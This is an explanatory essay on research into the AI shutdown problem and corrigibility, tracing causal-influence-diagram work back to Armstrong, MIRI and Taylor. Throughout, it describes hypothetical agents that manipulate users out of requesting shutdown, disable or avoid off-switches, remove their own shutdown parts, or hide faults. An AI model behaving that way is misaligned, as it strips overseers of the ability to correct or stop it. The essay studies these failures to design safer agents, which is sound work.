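The difference between alignment and obedience becomes clearer if the user's values change. Suppose the user now only wants the chatbot to do as they ask, so that carrying on is worth 1 after a request to continue and −1 after a request to stop. The honest chatbot still gives an expected utility of 1/2. The manipulative one carries on only when the user has asked it to stop, which happens half the time, so it gives −1/2, which is worse for the user than shutting it down.

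In 2020 Alexander Turner proposed non-obstruction as the underlying reason for wanting corrigible agents. Carey and Everitt's version starts with a set of possible changes to the human's values and behaviour. A policy is non-obstructive if, after each of these changes, the human would still do at least as well as with a shutdown:

E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]

Michael Dennis had suggested in a comment on Turner's proposal that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve this. Carey and Everitt's Theorem 14 largely confirms it. A policy is obedient and keeps the human vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that leaves a vigilant human vigilant.

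One direction follows from the earlier proof, since a vigilant human with an obedient agent always does at least as well as with a shutdown. To prove the other direction, Carey and Everitt imagine, for any flawed agent, a human whom the flaw harms greatly. Suppose an agent ignores one request in 1,000 and otherwise gives its user an average utility of 5. If each act of disobedience lowered the user's utility by 10,000, the average would fall to about −5. However rare a lapse is, some possible human would find it intolerable, so the definition requires obedience and vigilance with probability 1.

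The 2015 paper lists what a corrigible agent should do without proving that people need every item. Theorem 14 supports two of the items by showing that people who might change their minds can rely on an agent only if it obeys them and leaves them able to judge it. Caution is not necessary for non-obstruction, since keeping an agent that has made itself indispensable is still better than shutting it down. The theorem does not cover changes that make people less attentive. If new interests distracted a person from watching the agent, even a perfectly obedient agent could leave them worse off than a shutdown would.

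### Making the conditions into constraints

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises an ordinary reward R but considers only policies that meet the definition:

maximise E[R]

subject to P(the human is vigilant) = 1, P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1 and E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

If any policy meets the constraints, the algorithm returns one that is shutdown instructable. This follows from the definition, without assuming that indifference keeps people vigilant. In the example with the manipulative agent, the first constraint rules out manipulation no matter how large γ is.

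Åslund and Carey had described a simpler version of the problem in April 2019, in a forum post called *Corrigibility as Constrained Optimisation*. They asked what corrigibility would still require if the agent could not influence its button. They answered that the agent should have a reason to shut down when told to, should remain able to do so, and should otherwise maximise its normal utility. They assumed manipulation away, whereas the 2023 version adds the human who makes the request and requires the agent to keep that person vigilant.

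This addition creates a serious difficulty, which Carey and Everitt acknowledge. The definitions of vigilance and caution both contain U, the human's true utility function. Designers who knew U could tell the agent to maximise it and would have little need for a shutdown button. Corrigibility is meant to protect people when the designers get the utility function wrong. Suppose the designers of the manipulative agent wrongly believe that carrying on is worth 1 to every user. According to their function, a user who fails to ask for a shutdown has made no mistake, so the algorithm allows the manipulation it was supposed to prevent.

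Carey and Everitt therefore treat the algorithm as a target for more practical methods. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because the theorem requires vigilance with probability 1. Other AI systems could help people stay vigilant by debating an agent's plans, and interpretability tools could help by detecting lies. Penalties for large or irreversible effects could make an agent more cautious even if nobody's exact values are known. Obedience does not depend on U, but defining a shutdown is still a problem, for instance when an agent runs an electricity network or has handed its work to other systems.

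### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, avoids putting the human's utility function into the agent's safety rules. In Nayebi's model, the agent can propose an action and wait for approval, disable its off-switch and act without approval, or shut itself down. Its objective is a weighted sum of five parts, in descending order of weight:

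1. Waiting for approval
2. Keeping the off-switch as likely to work as before
3. Sending only true messages
4. Avoiding large effects on what could be achieved in future
5. Doing the task

The weights have to be far enough apart that the task cannot outweigh the safety rules. For example, if the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1, acting without approval loses 20 on the first part, because the score for waiting falls from 1 to −1. The agent could gain at most 19 on honesty, side effects and the task together, so it waits.

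Nayebi's agent can obey by waiting for approval, which does not require it to know the human's utility function. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, since an agent can accept correction and still do harm, or refuse correction and still do good. To show that his own agent benefits people, he therefore assumes that the human is vigilant and that a shutdown does no harm on average, and then applies Carey and Everitt's proof.

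The rule that the agent's messages must be true only partly helps with vigilance. An agent that sends no messages satisfies the rule, so it can keep quiet about a dangerous fault, as the 2015 agent could.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create others, provided that the new agents inherit the same five-part objective. The conditions for this theorem are more restrictive than they first appear. They require three safety margins, calculated from the weights, to be larger than

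2B_max · γ / (1 − γ)

where γ is now the discount factor, the value of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now, and B_max is the largest total score possible in a round. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and B_max is always more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent that cares so little about the future has much less reason to resist a shutdown in the first place, so the theorem does not cover the long-term planners that motivated the problem.

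If somebody removes these values from the agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this by describing an agent that misbehaves only if a given program eventually stops, which no algorithm can decide for every program. Checking the agent's behavior over a limited number of steps is feasible, though.

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto, returns to a definition based on incentives, calling a goal corrigible if it gives an agent no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to its goal. The method constructs a corrigible version of nearly any goal from predictions of the reward an agent would get if it could prevent updates without penalty. Causal indifference evaluates normal work in a similar way. The version published in 2026 describes the method as preserving performance, and its definition covers changes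 that people request through designated channels. Designers can apply this definition without the human's utility function, but unlike shutdown instructability, it does not guarantee that the human benefits.

Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem also concerns only the agent. His proposed solution gives the agent no preference between trajectories of different lengths, and *The Veto Variable* notes that this solution does not require the agent to be uncertain about its objective.

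Thorstad changes Thornley's definition so that it applies only in specified circumstances, because people may want different shutdown behaviour in different situations. He also replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request. An agent could then satisfy the definition while resisting shutdown in circumstances the designers had not specified. To specify the circumstances, they would have to know when shutdown is desirable, and vigilance is hard to specify for the same reason.

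## Could the causal versions have been written without the earlier work?

The causal papers combine a language, a problem, a set of test cases and a remedy. The language developed in decision analysis and statistics, independently of research on shutdown. Judging by the papers' references, proofs and acknowledgements, the other three came mainly from Armstrong, MIRI and Taylor, although researchers in value learning and decision theory found other ways to approach the problem.

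### Influence diagrams before AI safety

Decision analysts invented influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. Carey's thesis traces the diagrams to work by Miller and colleagues in 1976 and by Ronald Howard and James Matheson in 1984. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues instead used the diagrams to predict what a trained system will do.

The idea of measuring what an agent would gain from a variable is older still. In 1966 Howard defined the value of information as the extra utility a person can expect from observing a variable before deciding. In 1986 Ross Shachter added the value of control, the extra utility from being able to set the variable. Carey illustrates both with a game in which a player wins 1 for correctly guessing how a hidden coin has landed. The player can expect to win 0.5 on average. Seeing the coin first or being allowed to place it heads up raises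 this to 1, so information and control are each worth 0.5.

In 2010 Shachter and David Heckerman went further and compared the value of forcing a variable to take a particular outcome with the value of conditioning on that outcome. Decision analysts therefore had names for both intervening and conditioning in the year Armstrong published his first proposal. Everitt and colleagues explain that the intervention incentive they defined in 2019 is a positive value of control. Their contribution was a way to find it from the graph.

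The arrows in these older diagrams did not always represent causes. Heckerman and Shachter required only that anything a decision affects lie downstream of it. Suppose a decision always fixes the position of a switch, and the utility depends on the switch. One diagram runs from the decision to the switch to the utility. Another has two arrows from the decision, one to the switch and one straight to the utility. Both diagrams satisfy Heckerman and Shachter's rule and give the same results under every policy. But the second has no path through the switch to the utility, so it doesn't show the agent's reason to control the switch. Everitt and colleagues use a pair of diagrams like this to show why they need every arrow to be causal.

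The model behind the diagrams is credited to a 2002 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid, who had combined influence diagrams with functions that determine each variable. Dawid also criticized such functions, arguing that they force people to specify details they may know nothing about, and that these details can change the answer to a counterfactual question.

An example adapted from Carey's thesis shows the difficulty. Suppose a lawn is healthy 90% of the time with a sprinkler and 10% of the time without one. The sprinkler might help 90% of lawns and harm the rest, or it might help 80%, while 10% are healthy regardless and 10% are never healthy. Turning sprinklers on and off would give the same percentages in both cases. But if a lawn is healthy with the sprinkler on, the chance that it would also have been healthy with it off is zero in the first case and one in nine in the second. The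 definition of an instrumental control incentive also combines what happens under one decision with what would have happened under another, so Dawid's objection applies to it too.

Everitt and colleagues list which parts of *Agent Incentives* they inherited:

| Concept | Definition | Test on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Howard, 1966 | Inherited, with the first correct proof that it is complete |
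| Value of control | Shachter, 1986 | An incomplete test from 1986, replaced by a complete one |
| Response incentive | New | New |
| Instrumental control incentive | New | New |

Two other groups independently proved the completeness result for the value of information in 2020, one while studying how machines learn by imitation and the other while studying where a decision-maker should intervene and what it should observe. This is better evidence of independence than any list of references, because neither group started from shutdown.

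### Path-specific effects and fairness

The other half of the language comes from research on how causes produce their effects. In 2001 Pearl formally defined direct and indirect effects, building on 1992 work by James Robins and Sander Greenland. An indirect effect through a variable X is the change in the outcome when X takes the value it would have had under a different decision and everything else stays as it was. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an early version of *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, points out that its control incentive is equivalent to a non-zero indirect effect under every optimal policy.

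Fairness researchers had already used such effects. In 2017 Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed that a decision is fair to a person if changing an attribute such as gender would not have changed the decision. Silvia Chiappa argued in 2019 that this can be too strict. Carey recounts Chiappa's example of admissions at Berkeley, where women were admitted at a lower rate because they more often applied to selective departments.

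Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, whatever their gender. If 80% of men apply to the first and 80% of women to the second, the university admits 52% of men and 28% of women, so gender has a total effect of 24 percentage points. But if an applicant's gender changed and their choice of department did not, their chance of admission would stay the same. Chiappa would therefore leave out the path through the choice of department and measure unfairness along the remaining paths.

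Farquhar, Carey and Everitt used the same calculation in 2022, with a user's opinions in place of the department. Razieh Nabi, Daniel Malinsky and Ilya Shpitser had already turned it into a rule for making decisions in 2019, when they showed how to choose a policy while limiting its effects along particular paths. Everitt and colleagues cite this work in *Agent Incentives* and leave a path-specific version of their own tests to later research.

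Someone who knew only the fairness literature could therefore have arrived at path-specific objectives. Farquhar and colleagues, who did arrive at them, also knew the safety literature, since they present their method as a generalisation of several earlier safety proposals, including Taylor's.

### What the causal papers cite

The 2019 paper on causal influence diagrams cites the corrigibility paper and *Safely Interruptible Agents* in a survey of related work, among studies of agents that tamper with a shutdown signal. Everitt and colleagues say that such research often relied on philosophical arguments or single-purpose models, and they offer diagrams as a more general method. The earlier work helps motivate the project in this paper but isn't used in its mathematics.

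One of the paper's two main applications draws more on Armstrong's work. It concerns an AI that answers questions and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose people ask it whether a company will go bankrupt. The company has a 10% chance of failing by itself, but if people read a prediction of bankruptcy, investors will panic and the chance will rise to 95%.

| Prediction | Expected reward if people read it | Expected reward if nobody reads it |
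|---|---|---|
| The company will survive | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The company will go bankrupt | 0.9 | −0.8 |

An AI whose answers people always read will predict bankruptcy and help to cause it. In 2017 Armstrong proposed tossing a biased coin after asking the question. On heads, people read the answer and the AI gets no reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with what happened. The AI's reward depends only on what happens when nobody reads its answer, so it predicts survival.

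Everitt and colleagues draw one diagram for each side of the coin. When people read the answer, nothing in the world can affect the reward, and when they don't, the answer cannot affect the world, so neither diagram has a path from the answer through the world to the reward. They say this re-establishes findings from earlier work, and they thank Armstrong for his help with the paper. The coin has the same function as the random event on Armstrong's wire, so researchers tried out causal influence diagrams on a version of his 2010 idea as one of their first cases.

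Carey and colleagues were more explicit in 2020. They cite Soares and colleagues, along with Orseau and Armstrong, in a list of attempts to give AI systems desirable incentives, and write that they aim to "put this line of analysis on firmer footing". They thus present their work as taking its problem, but not its tools, from the earlier papers.

*Agent Incentives* then combined material from the 2019 and 2020 papers, but its reference list omits Armstrong's 2010 report, the corrigibility paper and *Safely Interruptible Agents*. When Everitt and colleagues mention that an AI system should respond to its shutdown button, they cite *The Off-Switch Game* instead. The two preprints show that the instrumental control incentive was connected to MIRI, which a reader couldn't tell from this list alone.

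References can mislead in the opposite way too, because authors sometimes cite a paper out of courtesy or because reviewers expect it. A long list of names in a related-work section proves little more than that the authors had heard of the papers. We learn more when a later paper uses something from an earlier one and would have to change without it.

*Human Control* passes that test in several places. Carey and Everitt quote the 2015 definition of corrigibility at length and compare their own definition with it item by item. Their diagram separates the decision to obey from the shutdown itself partly because of a failure that Soares and colleagues illustrated with construction machinery. Carey and Everitt also cite the 2015 paper for the weaknesses of utility indifference, including its neglect of equipment that is useful only during a shutdown.

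Carey and Everitt also use a theorem from the 2015 work, which they restate as a lemma, in a proof. The theorem is that the agent chooses its first action as if nobody will press the button. They need it because their conditions for utility indifference apply to the agent's first decision, so they have to know what that decision will be.

"Human Control" uses a theorem from the 2015 paper "Corrigibility" as a step in a proof, but it could have included its own proof, which is short. It uses the theorem only to analyse utility indifference, and its results about causal indifference, non-obstruction and the benefits of shutdown instructability do not depend on it. "Corrigibility" contributed more by identifying failures that the later paper has to avoid than by proving this theorem.

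The two groups were closely connected. In their acknowledgements, Carey and Everitt thank Soares for comments and thank Michael Dennis, whose conjecture about non-obstruction they largely confirmed. Carey recalls in his thesis that he discussed Pearl's causal models with Everitt in 2019 and thought the models might help with problems in AI safety. They spoke at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong had written his first report. Everitt had already used causal graphs in 2018 to study reward tampering. The earlier researchers soon used the causal work too, and by 2021 Everitt and colleagues listed a paper by Armstrong, Orseau and others among the applications of causal influence diagrams.

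### Carey's test of utility indifference

Carey had studied the shutdown problem before he worked on influence diagrams. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked whether agents that learn a person's values through cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) would still obey if their programmers had made a mistake. MIRI supported the research.

In his game, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which it is and advises the AI. But there is a 10% chance that a sign error in the code makes the AI count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. An AI with this error always takes the risky action, whatever the human advises. This leads to the loss of 50 in 5% of games. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the human can expect no more than

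0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

Carey then adds a shutdown button, which leaves the human with 0, and tries several ways to make the AI respect it.

| Safeguard | What the faulty AI does | Can the human expect a gain? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides for itself whether to obey | Ignores the request | No |
| The code forces the AI to obey | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same, but the AI can avoid the button | Avoids it | No |
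| A large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does an AI without the error | No |
| Utility indifference, if avoiding the button loses the AI a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| Utility indifference, if avoiding the button gains the AI a little | Avoids the button | No |

In the cases where the human can gain, one strategy is to recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI does something else. This earns 1 from a working AI and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

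The last two rows use what Carey calls a very naive form of utility indifference. Once the AI reaches the point where the human can stop it, it gets as much for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on. It therefore has no reason to resist at that point, but a trivial gain is enough to make it take another route. Carey suggests it might find a use for the button's physical parts, much as Armstrong warned in 2010 that an indifferent agent might dismantle its explosives for raw materials. The other route can also represent the AI removing the parts of itself that would carry out a shutdown. Read that way, the game reproduces the 2015 result that an agent will give up its shutdown behaviour if keeping it is even slightly inconvenient.

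He could not find a satisfactory repair. If the reward for stopping exactly matched the value of avoiding the button, the AI would have no reason to prefer either, so its behaviour would be undefined. If the AI let the human break every such tie, it would have to defer whenever it could affect the chance of a shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

Carey judged all these agents by the requirements in the corrigibility paper. He listed four, and found that value learning with the usual repairs could violate each of them. He therefore knew the method and its flaws by 2017, regardless of what *Agent Incentives* cites. In April 2019 he and Åslund proposed treating corrigibility as a constraint, and *Human Control* developed that idea using diagrams. Carey, at least, was working on the shutdown problem before he used causal language to describe it.

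### Who supplied the remedy

The remedy was formulated in causal terms before anyone drew it as an influence diagram. Carey and Everitt credit causal indifference to Taylor's 2016 post, which followed a suggestion in the 2015 paper that counterfactual reasoning might help. Their pseudocode keeps Taylor's two interventions but leaves out the hidden die.

The causal solution could probably have been found independently, since *Stop buttons and causal graphs* reached it with only the stop-button problem and some knowledge of causal graphs. Once someone asks how to make an agent treat a button as outside its influence, the obvious answer in Pearl's notation is to cut the arrows into the button. It is harder to see how anyone would have asked that question without the earlier work on indifference.

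### Two other routes to an agent that accepts shutdown

*The Off-Switch Game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first released in 2016, is the best candidate for a separate starting point. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The human knows the value V of the robot's action, but the robot is uncertain about it. Acting is worth E[V] to the robot, switching off is worth 0, and waiting for a perfectly rational human is worth E[max(V, 0)], because the human will allow the action only if V is positive. Since

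E[max(V, 0)] ≥ max(E[V], 0)

the robot never loses by waiting. Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10.

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |

In the second row, the robot will wait for a human who never errs but not for one who errs 20% of the time.

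In this remedy, the robot defers because the human's choice is evidence about V. The remedy takes nothing from utility indifference, since the robot receives no compensation for being switched off and does not ignore the switch. In the 2015 method, by contrast, the evidence carried by an unpressed button leads the agent to manage the news.

The problem depends more on the earlier work. Carey reports that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim their approach gives an incentive towards corrigibility in the sense used by Soares and colleagues, so they were pursuing a goal from the 2015 paper. Carey and colleagues trace the underlying concern about the incentives of intelligent agents further back, to Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012.

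Somebody could have built a causal model of shutdown from this game alone. Carey and Everitt point out that their model, unlike the game, allows the agent any set of options at each step and the human any behaviour. This generalisation requires no formula from the corrigibility paper. But the game has no mechanical arm and no machines that keep running after a shutdown, so a researcher who started from it would have had to discover both failures independently. Without them, there would have been little reason to prefer causal indifference to the older kind.

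Thornley's POST agents, which have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, come from decision theory. Thornley starts from the idea that an agent's preferences can be incomplete, so that it lacks a preference between two options without considering them equally good. If one option then gains a small bonus, an agent that considered them equally good will choose that option, whereas an agent that had no preference may still have none. Utility indifference makes two expected values equal, and in Carey's game a trivial gain was enough to make them unequal. Thornley wanted an agent that would not change when it shuts down for the sake of such a gain.

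Thornley's solution uses neither Armstrong's compensation nor Taylor's interventions. But a POST agent that meets his other conditions ignores the probability of an early shutdown, much as Armstrong's agent does, and makes similar bad bets.

Thornley, however, took his problem from the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, keeping all its requirements except the one about subagents. His work therefore shows that a researcher can reach something like indifference without causal models, but not that the problem in the causal papers could have been found without Soares and colleagues.
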